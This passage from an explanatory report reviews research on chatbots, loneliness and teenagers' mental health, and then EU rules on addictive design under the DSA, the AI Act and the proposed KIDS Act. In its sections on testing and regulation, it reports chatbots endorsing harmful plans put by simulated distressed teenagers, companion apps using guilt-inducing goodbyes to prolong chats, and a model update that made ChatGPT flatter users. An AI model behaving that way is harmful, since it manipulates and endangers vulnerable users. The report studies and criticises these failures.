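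None of these studies compared teenagers' sleep or mood with and without personalised ranking. The Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues came closest, but its participants were adults and it recorded how they felt about individual tweets.

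## What is known about the effects of chatbots on young people?

Most of the good evidence on chatbots and wellbeing comes from adults. In randomised trials lasting two to four weeks, general-purpose chatbots had small effects on loneliness and attachment and no clear effect on mood. In surveys, teenagers who confide in chatbots tend to be more distressed, but very few studies have followed teenagers for long enough to show whether the distress or the confiding came first.

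### Two weeks without ChatGPT

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of regular chatbot use by paying people to stop. They recruited 625 American ChatGPT users through Prolific, a site for paid research participants that accepts only adults. Half, chosen at random, gave up AI assistants for two weeks, and the rest gave them up for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

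Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group, a small effect. This group also met people in person more often (by 0.18 SD) and felt better supported (by 0.10 SD), but their mood did not clearly change. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 SD among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey.

Few of the participants treated ChatGPT as a friend. For 84%, the most common use was productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that without it they had asked relatives for recipes or talked through ideas with colleagues. So a chatbot might make people slightly lonelier, even if they don't become attached to it, by answering questions they would otherwise have asked someone else. The same could happen to a 15-year-old who asks ChatGPT about homework instead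 of messaging a classmate, but the trial didn't include minors.

The loneliness result is also fairly fragile. Zhao and colleagues designed the trial to detect effects of 0.3 standard deviations or more, and participants knew which group they were in. In the one-day group, 26% dropped out before the end, compared with 14% of the two-week group, although adjusting for this gave similar estimates. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day gained no more from stopping than lighter users did, which is odd if time spent causes the loneliness. People who had held an account for longer did gain more.

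### Does a warmer chatbot create attachment?

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted the internal calculations of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, to produce five versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

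The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones. Participants answered on scales from 0 to 100.

| What participants reported | Effect of a warm chatbot, in points |
|---|---|
| Found it engaging | +7.4 |
| Found it likeable | +5.4 |
| Found it helpful | +0.2 (no clear difference) |
| Felt understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Felt sad when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Relied on it | +2.7 |
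| Felt comfortable sharing personal information | +2.5 |

The warm versions were 11 points more engaging in the first conversation but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Sadness at parting rose over the same month, and faster with the warm versions. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" separating from "liking", a pattern that psychologists also see in addiction. It's an early sign of addiction at most, since the effects were modest and most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose a daily routine.

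People who talked to the chatbot for four weeks showed no discernible benefit to their emotional or social health compared with a separate group of 1,506 people who had talked to it only once. Moderately warm versions created the most attachment, while the warmest put some people off. Giving the chatbot a memory of earlier chats did not change how much people liked it, which is surprising because companion apps promote this feature heavily.

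Because the appeal of a warm chatbot declines over time, a developer that trains a chatbot on ratings of single conversations will overestimate how much people will like a warm one a month later.

### Time spent in the MIT and OpenAI trial

In an earlier trial, researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people, whose average age was 40, to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

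People who talked to a voice finished slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent than those who typed. Those who were assigned personal topics finished slightly lonelier, but less dependent, than those who chose their own. The differences in loneliness were only 0.03 or 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4. Even these comparisons aren't fully randomised, because the researchers adjusted for time spent chatting, which the assignment had changed. People with the expressive voice chatted for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for those who typed.

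People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. This is a correlation, since participants chose how long to continue after the first five minutes. A breakup in the second week, for example, might well have made someone both lonelier and more likely to talk to ChatGPT. Even the heaviest user averaged only 28 minutes a day.

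Loneliness fell slightly across the whole trial. But every participant used a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not tell whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the season, caused the fall.

The companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), adds evidence from ordinary use. It draws on automated checks for emotional content in more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and a survey of over 4,000 users. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional content, so averages may not describe them well. The paper also discusses the same four-week trial, so it doesn't independently confirm the trial's results.

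### Do AI companions relieve loneliness?

Companion chatbots can reduce loneliness in the short term. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), co-written by De Freitas, who also led the study of manipulative goodbyes, reports experiments in which people felt less lonely after talking to a companion chatbot. The reduction was about the same as after talking to another person, and it recurred over a week of daily use.

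This relief may not lead to lasting benefits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion every day or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people, though a trial this small could easily miss an effect of 0.1 SD. Four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

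Chatbots built to improve wellbeing have stronger evidence behind them. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of Flourish, the wellness app that never gave a manipulative goodbye in De Freitas's tests. Students who used it reported more positive feelings than the comparison group. A trial of a purpose-built app is weak evidence of how talking to a fictional boyfriend every night affects a lonely teenager.

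Longer studies of social use are less encouraging. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. Increased social use of chatbots predicted increased loneliness when they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not clearly predict a loss of connection. Whether chatbot use looks like a cause of loneliness or a response to it can therefore depend on the measure used.

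*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and followed up about a year later. Sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because people spent less time with others. Only 439 people answered the second survey. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but no correction can fully recover the missing 63% of answers. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* describes the link as a correlation and suggests that people with few friends are the most at risk.

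Replika users show a similar mixture of comfort and distress. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study of nearly 2,000 users' Reddit posts from the year before and the year after they first mentioned the app. The later posts discussed relationships more, but also contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of similar people who didn't use it. The university calls this causal evidence, which seems too strong. People may start using Replika just as their lives are getting worse, and matching users with non-users on their earlier posts would not reveal that.

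Chatbots may both comfort and harm the same person. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed students three times. Those who felt supported by chatbots tended to be less lonely later, but also more anxious about social interaction, which predicted more loneliness. Students with good support from real people got more of the benefit and less of the anxiety.

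### What studies of teenagers have found

Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, reviewed the research on adolescents and found mostly one-time surveys. One study they describe followed Chinese adolescents over time and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. This supports the idea that distress comes before dependence, although the study dates from 2024 and was not limited to generative AI.

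Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR in October 2026 that preliminary findings suggest that children with worse mental health seek out AI and that using it "may be exacerbating" their problems. Her team has a study of middle-school pupils awaiting publication.

The surveys show that many distressed young people use chatbots. In Ontario, 21% of 39,761 pupils in grades 4 to 12 had asked a chatbot for help with feelings or relationships, and those who had were more likely to have serious emotional problems and to feel isolated, according to a summary by uOttawa. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports on a national survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21, nearly a fifth of whom had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. The journal article, *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among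 US Adolescents* (2026), reports that the odds were 1.9 times as high among those who had recently spoken to a doctor about their mental health. So at least some of these young people were using a chatbot as well as professional help.

Why young people use chatbots seems to matter more than how much they use them. Nagata and colleagues cite a study of young adults in which those who used AI for emotional support were more depressed and anxious than others, while those who used it to learn were less depressed and anxious. A survey that counts only hours would combine the two groups and might find no link between chatbot use and mental health.

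Surveys that asked teenagers directly about harm have also produced very different results. In a survey of 3,466 American adolescents described by Nagata and colleagues, 47% reported at least one harm from a chatbot and 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. In the Common Sense Media survey, only 17% of young chatbot users recalled seeing anything that "wasn't OK" or wasn't meant for their age. Myers and colleagues found that 9% of adolescents reported harmful experiences and 65% thought AI had helped them or a friend. These surveys asked different questions of different samples, but it's hard to believe that chatbots had urged 14.7% of one sample to harm themselves when only 17% of another remembered seeing anything inappropriate. The 14.7% figure is best treated as a reason to investigate until someone checks such answers against chat logs.

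### What counts as emotional dependence?

Dependence is hard to study partly because researchers measure it in different ways. Fang and colleagues asked how upset people felt when separated from the chatbot and how much they needed it. After a week, the average score was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, so most participants had hardly any dependence to begin with. Kirk and colleagues used sadness at the end of conversations as their main measure of attachment.

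Nagata and colleagues suggest that doctors could use a scale of 11 statements, each scored from 1 to 5. Some describe withdrawal, such as feeling restless or irritable without AI, and others concern work, such as trouble completing tasks without it. A student who relies on ChatGPT for every essay could score highly without feeling any affection for it, while a teenager in love with a Character.AI persona might score lower. The scale has no cut-off for deciding who has a problem, so researchers can't yet use it to estimate the percentage of teenagers who are emotionally dependent on chatbots.

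In the Common Sense Media survey, a quarter of the children who had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI said they sometimes felt it understood them better than most people do. This could be the start of emotional dependence, or the children could be right, since a 13-year-old's friends may not be very understanding.

### How this compares with the evidence on feeds

Studies of chatbots have been much smaller and shorter than studies of social media. The Facebook and Instagram deactivation trials each had more than 15,000 participants, compared with 625 in the equivalent ChatGPT trial. Researchers have tracked American children's social media use and symptoms for three years, while the longest chatbot studies described above lasted about one year.

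Chatbots also change before the results of studies appear. Fang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced with several generations of models. Character.AI has banned open-ended chat for minors, so a study of how it affected 15-year-olds before the ban would describe a product they can no longer officially use. Feeds change too, but a TikTok user in 2026 still scrolls through short videos much as they did in 2021.

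Chatbots are easier to experiment on than feeds. Anyone can download an open-weight model, change a single trait and test it on volunteers, as Kirk and colleagues did, whereas nobody outside TikTok can change its ranking. There is therefore already randomised evidence that a particular chatbot design choice increases attachment in adults, but almost no comparable evidence on how feed design affects wellbeing.

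### Researchers posing as distressed teenagers

Researchers test chatbots by writing the child's side of the conversation themselves, because it would be unethical to expose distressed children to an unsafe chatbot. Nagata and colleagues report that in one such test, 90% of companion and therapy chatbots supported a fictional depressed teenager's plan to isolate herself and talk only to chatbots.

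That figure is the worst result from a broader test. The psychiatrist Andrew Clark (2025) presented ten chatbots with three fictional teenagers, each of whom asked for support for two harmful or unwise plans. The chatbots endorsed 19 of the 60 proposals, or 32%. None rejected every plan, and four endorsed at least half. The overall rate is still alarming for products that offer emotional support. However, it depends heavily on which plans the researcher chooses, and ten chatbots are too few to give a reliable failure rate for the whole market.

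In other tests that Nagata and colleagues cite, companion chatbots often failed to recognise references to suicide. When researchers posed as adolescents and asked chatbots about eating and weight, the replies often reflected social ideals of appearance instead of clinical advice, even when the questions hinted at disordered eating.

All these tests covered only the versions available at the time. The 2026 benchmark by Archiwaranguprok and colleagues included newer models and simulated teenagers, but it checked for behaviour such as claiming affection, so we can't tell from it whether current models would talk Clark's teenagers out of their plans. Simulated tests also leave out how a real teenager would react. A 14-year-old might ignore bad advice or keep asking until the chatbot complied.

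### How many users are in crisis?

OpenAI can search for signs of distress across all of ChatGPT, and in October 2025 it published estimates of how common they were among its roughly 800 million weekly users.

| Possible sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
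| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Any company would find it hard to respond safely to more than a million people a week. A chatbot that handled 99% of the conversations about suicide well would still fail about 12,000 people every week.

The estimates are uncertain because OpenAI was looking for rare events. If its software wrongly flagged one ordinary user in 1,000, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.1%, two-thirds of the published figure for attachment. The software could also miss people who hide their distress. OpenAI gave no separate figures for minors, and outsiders can't check the estimates against the conversations.

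These numbers also don't measure harm that ChatGPT caused. Among so many users, some will be suicidal in any given week whatever the chatbot does, and some may be safer because they talked to it. OpenAI could make the data more informative by reporting how often users' distress eases or worsens over later conversations, and how this changes when it releases a new model.

### What deaths and case reports can establish

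The Garcia and Raine lawsuits concern two American teenagers who died by suicide after using Character.AI and ChatGPT respectively. Psychiatrists have also published reports of patients whose delusions began or worsened during long conversations with chatbots.

Such cases can establish some things that surveys can't, because chat logs show what a chatbot wrote to a vulnerable person, whether it offered help and whether its safeguards worked. If a model repeatedly encouraged someone who had described a plan to die, that is a serious failure whatever the effect on the average user. Logs may also show whether a delusion was present before the conversations or first appeared in them. Doctors have long used case reports in this way to spot rare drug side effects that trials were too small to detect.

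Individual cases can't show how often chatbots cause such harm, because they include only people who came to the attention of a doctor, lawyer or journalist. Chatbot use before a death is also not, by itself, evidence that the chatbot caused it. Pew found that about 64% of American teenagers use chatbots. If chatbots had no effect on suicide, and teenagers who died by suicide were as likely as others to use them, about 64% of those who died would still have been users. To test for an effect, researchers would need to compare chatbot use among young people who attempted suicide with use among similar young people who did not, accounting for how distressed each group already was.

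The evidence on psychosis also doesn't establish cause and effect. In a survey of 1,003 young adults that Nagata and colleagues describe, those at elevated risk of psychosis had more than twice the odds of using AI intensively. Chatbots might worsen their symptoms by agreeing with suspicious or grandiose ideas, but people who are becoming unwell may also stay up all night talking to chatbots.

Collections of cases can look like stronger evidence than they are. The eighth "case" in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a review of reports linking chatbots to delusions, is a survey of 1,004 Chinese university students that could not determine whether chatbot use or depression came first. The ninth is an article proposing a theory about adolescents, not a report on a patient.

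## How is the EU applying its existing law to addictive design?

The European Commission has begun to act against addictive design while researchers still disagree about how much harm feeds do. In 2026 it issued preliminary findings that TikTok, Instagram and Facebook had broken the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. These are formal accusations, which the companies can still contest. As of early November 2026, none had led to a publicly reported final decision, fine or binding commitment.

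### What the Digital Services Act requires

No article of the DSA bans infinite scroll or autoplay. The Commission relies instead on more general duties.

| Article | Who must comply | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | Online platforms open to minors, except small companies | Give minors a high level of privacy, safety and security, and show them no advertisements based on profiling |
| 34 | Very large platforms and search engines | Assess the risks their design creates, every year and before launching a feature likely to affect those risks critically |
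| 35 | Very large platforms and search engines | Reduce those risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures |
| 38 | Very large platforms and search engines | Offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling |

A service can count as very large once it has 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission supervises these services and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

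The case against addictive design depends mostly on Article 34, which covers serious harm to physical and mental wellbeing and requires companies to consider how their recommender systems contribute to it. The article doesn't mention addiction, but DSA Observatory's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* (2026) points to Recital 83, a passage in the law's preamble about interface design that "may stimulate behavioural addictions". Recitals help courts interpret a law but impose no duties.

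Article 34 of the DSA (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065*, 2022) covers foreseeable effects as well as actual ones. The Commission therefore doesn't have to prove that TikTok has already made children ill. Most researchers would set a higher standard for a claim about cause.

Article 38, which seems to address personalised ranking most directly, only requires companies to offer an alternative, and users have to find it and switch it on. In Amnesty's French poll, almost half of the young people surveyed didn't know that platforms personalise what they see, so they are unlikely to look for the setting.

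### The guidelines on minors

In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on how platforms can meet Article 28. They cover problematic and addictive behaviours, grooming, cyberbullying and harmful content (European Commission, *Commission publishes guidelines on the protection of minors*, 2025). The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission will use them as a reference when it judges whether a platform complies (European Audiovisual Observatory, *European Commission guidelines on the protection of minors*).

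Much of the advice concerns default settings, because most users rarely change them. CADE's *EU guidelines on keeping children safe online under the Digital Services Act* reports that platforms should turn off notifications that may encourage constant use. The guidelines also advise platforms to switch off autoplay and streaks for minors by default, and to recommend posts based more on what children say they want than on how they behave. This advice applies to many services that are too small to be covered by Article 34.

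### TikTok Lite

The Commission's quickest success came in 2024. That April, TikTok launched TikTok Lite, a version of its app, in France and Spain. It included a scheme that gave users points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, and they could exchange the points for rewards such as Amazon vouchers. On 22 April the Commission opened proceedings because it suspected that TikTok had not assessed the risk of addiction, especially for children, before the launch. It also threatened to suspend the scheme.

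TikTok suspended the scheme itself two days later. In August it made a binding commitment to withdraw the scheme from the EU and not to launch a replacement that would get around the commitment. The case took about three and a half months.

The Commission never ruled that the scheme was addictive, so the case is weak precedent for what Article 34 prohibits. The case was also fairly easy, because the scheme was new, openly paid people to watch, and could be dropped without changing TikTok's main app. Infinite scroll and personalised ranking are central to that app, so TikTok has much more reason to defend them.

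### TikTok's addictive design

On 6 February 2026 the European Commission issued a preliminary finding against TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender system. The Commission argues that constantly "rewarding" users with new videos puts their brains into "autopilot mode" and may lead to compulsive behaviour (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It drew on TikTok's risk reports, internal data and documents, and answers to official questions, as well as published research and interviews with experts, including specialists in behavioural addiction.

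Few outside researchers have had access to so much material, but the announcement gives no figures from it. Published research on compulsive use rarely isolates the effects of these features, so TikTok's internal data probably matter more to the case than the scientific literature.

The Commission accuses TikTok of failing to properly assess the risk and failing to reduce it. On assessment, it says TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use, including how long minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it. Night-time use is a good indicator, because a 13-year-old watching videos at 2 a.m. on a school night is almost certainly losing sleep. How often someone opens an app is harder to interpret, because people also open apps to answer messages. This is less of a problem for TikTok, which children mainly use to scroll through short videos.

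The Commission considers TikTok's screen-time tools ineffective at reducing the risk because they are easy to dismiss and add little friction. A reminder that disappears with one tap leaves the decision to stop to someone already absorbed in the feed. Parental controls take time and skill to set up, so they do not protect children whose parents lack either.

The Commission wants TikTok to change its basic design, for example by disabling features such as infinite scroll over time, introducing effective screen-time breaks (including at night), and adapting the recommender system.

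TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). It also argued that experts have no single approach to limiting screen time, so it offers tools that let people decide for themselves, including time limits, prompts to close the app at night and badges for users who stick to their limits (Euronews, *TikTok's addictive design breaches EU law, Commission says*, 2026). Nobody has established a safe number of minutes, but the Commission's complaint is that the tools don't help people keep to limits they have chosen. TikTok could respond by publishing how much use falls when someone sets a limit.

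It would be easier for the Commission to prove that TikTok failed to assess risks properly than to justify a redesign. To prove the failure, it can compare TikTok's risk reports with the data the company held. To justify a redesign, it also has to show that the existing tools don't work and that the changes it wants are proportionate.

### Instagram and Facebook

The Commission made very similar accusations against Meta on 10 July 2026, about the same four kinds of feature. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) cites the same kinds of evidence. The Commission alleged that Meta, too, had disregarded information about minors' use at night, and that it had not considered how optimising formats such as reels and stories could lead to excessive use.

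Meta already turns on some time-management tools for teenagers by default, but the Commission found that teenagers can easily dismiss them, as they can TikTok's. It also thought that parental controls required too much technical knowledge and effort, and that tips and links on a separate "safety centre" page did little to reduce the risk.

The European Commission wants Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks and make its recommender systems "less engagement-oriented". Changing the defaults is milder than a ban, because users could turn both features back on. The requirement to be "less engagement-oriented" is much harder to apply, because the announcement sets no measure for how much change would be enough. Meta could, for example, reduce the weight on viewing time by 5% and claim to have complied.

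Meta may examine the Commission's evidence and reply in writing. The Commission issued a separate preliminary finding in April 2026 that Meta fails to keep children under 13 off both platforms, and it is still investigating whether Meta's recommender systems cause rabbit-hole effects.

### TikTok's "rabbit holes"

The finding of 6 November 2026 concerns TikTok's recommender system itself. Commission officials said it was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations, according to Martin (2026) in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*. A rabbit hole is a long run of similar videos that the system recommends because the user watched or liked earlier ones.

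Martin reports that investigators obtained internal TikTok documents and studied roughly 20,000 videos, with advice from mental health professionals and system designers. They deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. One such video is probably harmless, but the officials argued that hundreds in a row can damage a vulnerable person's mental health. The Brussels Times' *EU flags TikTok’s algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks* (2026) lists anxiety, lower self-esteem and worsening eating disorders among the feared effects.

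TikTok had recognised part of the problem. In its 2025 risk report it accepted that repeated exposure to what it calls "Concentrated Content" can harm wellbeing even when every video follows its rules. Its main remedy is "dispersion", software that tries to avoid recommending a series of similar videos on certain themes. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, identifies several gaps in the report:

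- TikTok gave one set of ratings to all "online engagement risks", so readers can't tell how serious it thinks rabbit holes are.
- It did not disclose how many similar videos in a row it considers too many.
- It rated the remaining risk as medium partly because it removes videos that break its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion deals with videos that don't break the rules, so the number of removals is no evidence that it works.

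The Commission concluded that dispersion is ineffective, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while. This fits what happened to Amnesty's test accounts. But the Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, which means outsiders can't judge whether its tests resembled a real teenager's use. TikTok had objected that an earlier experiment by campaigners did not. TikTok can examine the Commission's evidence and has rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", as Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026) reports.

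TikTok may hold better evidence than either side has published. Martin describes an internal review, first reported by Bloomberg, which found that TikTok had left a control group of about 10% of its users without changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The control group included Chase Nasca, an American 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. His death can't establish what difference they would have made for him, but comparing the control group with other users could show whether the changes reduced repeated exposure, and perhaps whether they affected how long people watched.

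The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly say they want, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to use and test the algorithm regularly. Dropping viewing time would have removed the signal that narrowed the feeds of Amnesty's test accounts, because the researcher only watched or skipped videos. It might have less effect for ordinary users, since the analysis of real TikTok data cited in *AutoLike* found that likes and follows influenced recommendations most. Other engagement signals can also favour the same videos. In the invented app used earlier to explain ranking, Video B would still rank above Video A without viewing time, by 0.19 points to 0.15, because more people comment on it.

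### When a decision might come

After a company replies to preliminary findings, the Commission consults the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators. The Commission can then issue a non-compliance decision, with or without a fine, or accept binding commitments from the company. The company can challenge a decision in the EU's courts.

TikTok settled one part of its case this way in December 2025, but the commitments concerned advertising transparency. The Commission's first DSA fine, €120 million against X that month, concerned misleading verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data. The fine came almost 17 months after the preliminary findings. At that pace, a decision on TikTok's addictive design would come in about July 2027, and an appeal could take years more.

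The fine could be far larger than X's. Stokel-Walker notes that TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, and 6% of that, the maximum fine, is about $11 billion. In setting the amount, the Commission has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

### How far EU law reaches chatbots

The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI must comply by January 2027 with the duties to assess and reduce risks, including risks to minors and to mental wellbeing. *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, points out that model updates change a chatbot quickly, so OpenAI may have to repeat its assessments more often than an older platform would. An update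 like the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users could need a new assessment before release.

It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain that it is based on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function, but many conversations involve no web search. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. If the Commission rejects that reading, the DSA will protect teenagers less when they confide in ChatGPT than when they use it to search for news.

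Article 28 applies to online platforms, which spread users' content to the public, so it may not apply to ChatGPT even though Articles 34 and 35 do. AI companions are even harder to fit into the DSA. An app such as Replika, in which one person talks privately to a chatbot, doesn't look much like a platform. Character.AI looks more like one, because its users publish personas for others to talk to. A chatbot inside Instagram or X is easier to regulate under the DSA, since those services already have to assess their risks.

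The EU's AI Act could apply to chatbots of any size. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that distort people's behaviour, either through purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques or by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age. Both bans apply even if distorting behaviour was not the system's objective. Companies that break them risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

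However, both bans apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The companion apps that made users feel guilty for saying goodbye are a plausible target, but in the experiment with adults, the most effective reply kept people chatting for less than 90 seconds longer. A regulator would need evidence of something worse, such as a chatbot that repeatedly discouraged a distressed child from talking to anyone else. The bans would probably not cover ordinary warmth or a question at the end of each reply.

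### Is a duty to assess risk too vague?

Some lawyers doubt that such general duties can outlaw a particular feature. In *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok’s “addictive design” breaches the DSA*, the law firm Slaughter and May asks what the Commission must prove before it can force a redesign, and whether compliance can really require platforms to discourage people from using them. *Press-Release Governance* (2026), published on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog, argues that the finding against Meta has a "contestable legal basis" and is better understood as strategic and symbolic.

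Companies have also had little official guidance on what counts as enough. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises the European Board for Digital Services for identifying no best practices in its first report on these risks, although the DSA requires it to.

But the companies had reason to know which risk to look for. In its 2024 risk report, Google named the possibility that YouTube "stimulates behavioural addictions in children", according to the digital rights group EDRi. Google's listed responses included break reminders, bedtime reminders and switching off autoplay for supervised accounts.

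General wording also makes the law harder to evade. If the EU had banned only infinite scroll, TikTok could have loaded videos in batches of 50, and the ban would not have covered TikTok Lite's vouchers. A list of addictive features drawn up in 2022, when the EU adopted the DSA, would probably have left out chatbots. The Commission's newer proposals name specific features. Such rules would spare the Commission from arguing about each feature under Article 35, but they could become outdated more quickly.

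The objection is therefore much weaker against the duty to assess risk than against the specific changes the Commission wants. Article 35 requires effective measures but leaves companies some choice about which to use. If TikTok could show that a compulsory night-time break reduced minors' late-night use as much as removing infinite scroll would, the Commission would struggle to justify requiring both. TikTok could test this by randomly assigning users to one version or the other.

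## What would the proposed EU KIDS Act and Digital Fairness Act change?

The European Commission has proposed two laws that, unlike the DSA, explicitly address addictive features. The EU KIDS Act, proposed on 17 September 2026, would set a minimum age for social media accounts and restrict how feeds, games and chatbots treat minors. The Digital Fairness Act (DFA), proposed on 11 November 2026, would change EU consumer law and let users of any age turn off features that encourage compulsive use. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) describes the proposals as the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, which create legal duties.

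### Age limits for accounts

The KIDS Act's age limits would cover social networks and video-sharing platforms. The table combines the accounts in Galissaire's *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (2026) and Dreyer's *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*.

| Age | What the child could have |
|---|---|
| Under 13 | No account. From age 3, a parent's account could give access to video services made for young children, for up to an hour a day, with search and recommendations off |
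| 13 and 14 | A "mini account" that a parent sets up and supervises, with restricted features and contacts, for up to an hour a day |
| 15 to 17 | Their own account, with the protections for minors described below |

The proposal would ban under-13s from having accounts, but headlines about a ban overstate its effect. Dreyer points out that it sets no age limit for watching without an account, as people can on YouTube, and that its definition of a social network excludes messaging services. At 15, children would be free to open an account, but parents in Germany would still have to consent to the processing of their child's data.

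The age limit would apply to any service with at least one of several features, including livestreaming to an open audience, contact with strangers, recommendations based on profiling, and a design that encourages heavy use. Every popular platform currently has at least one, and small companies would get no exemption. In principle, a company could escape the limit by removing all of these features, which would leave something like a feed of friends' posts in date order.

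Parents could shorten the one-hour daily limit but not extend it. It would apply to each service separately, so a 14-year-old with mini accounts on TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat could still spend three hours a day on them, about the average the Survey Center on American Life estimated for US teenagers' social media use. The cap would mainly affect children who spend most of their time on one app.

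### Who would have to prove their age

Once the law applied, platforms would have six months to find out which account holders were under 15. They would then have to deactivate every account whose holder's age they could not establish. They could skip the check if they were already highly confident that someone was old enough, for example because the account had a stored credit card or was opened many years ago.

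The act's design duties would affect many more adults. According to Galissaire, they apply to all users by default, and a provider may lift them only after age assurance has shown that the user is over 18. An adult who refused every check would therefore get the version of the service meant for minors. The proposal requires age verification in some situations and allows less exact methods, such as age estimation, in others.

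### What platforms could no longer do to minors

Article 9 covers social media and video-sharing platforms. Companies must not design or run them in ways "intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors", as Galissaire summarises it. The article identifies several such designs:

- autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks
- notifications meant to pull minors back to the service
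- rewards for posting or livestreaming
- mechanisms that press users to return regularly or lose a benefit, as streaks do

Either a company's intention or a feature's likely effect would be enough for a breach. An internal memo that set a target of more late-night use by teenagers could be evidence of a breach even if the feature failed to increase that use. A company with good intentions could also be in breach if its feature was likely to increase it.

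The KIDS Act would make parts of the Commission's voluntary 2025 guidelines on minors binding and extend design duties to online games, app stores and chatbots. It would also change what the Commission has to prove. In its DSA case against TikTok, the Commission must show that the company's measures against a risk are inadequate. Under Article 9 of the KIDS Act, the Commission could start from a list of features that the law already treats as a problem.

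The act would create no new regulator. The authorities that enforce the DSA would supervise social media, video-sharing and gaming platforms and app stores, and those that enforce the AI Act would supervise chatbots. IO+'s *Meta, OpenAI face crackdown under new EU Kids Act* (2026), an AI-written news report from the morning of the launch, gave a maximum fine of 6% of revenue. That matches the DSA's ceiling, but the AI Act sets its own fines, so the figure may not apply to chatbots.

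### The rule on emotional dependence

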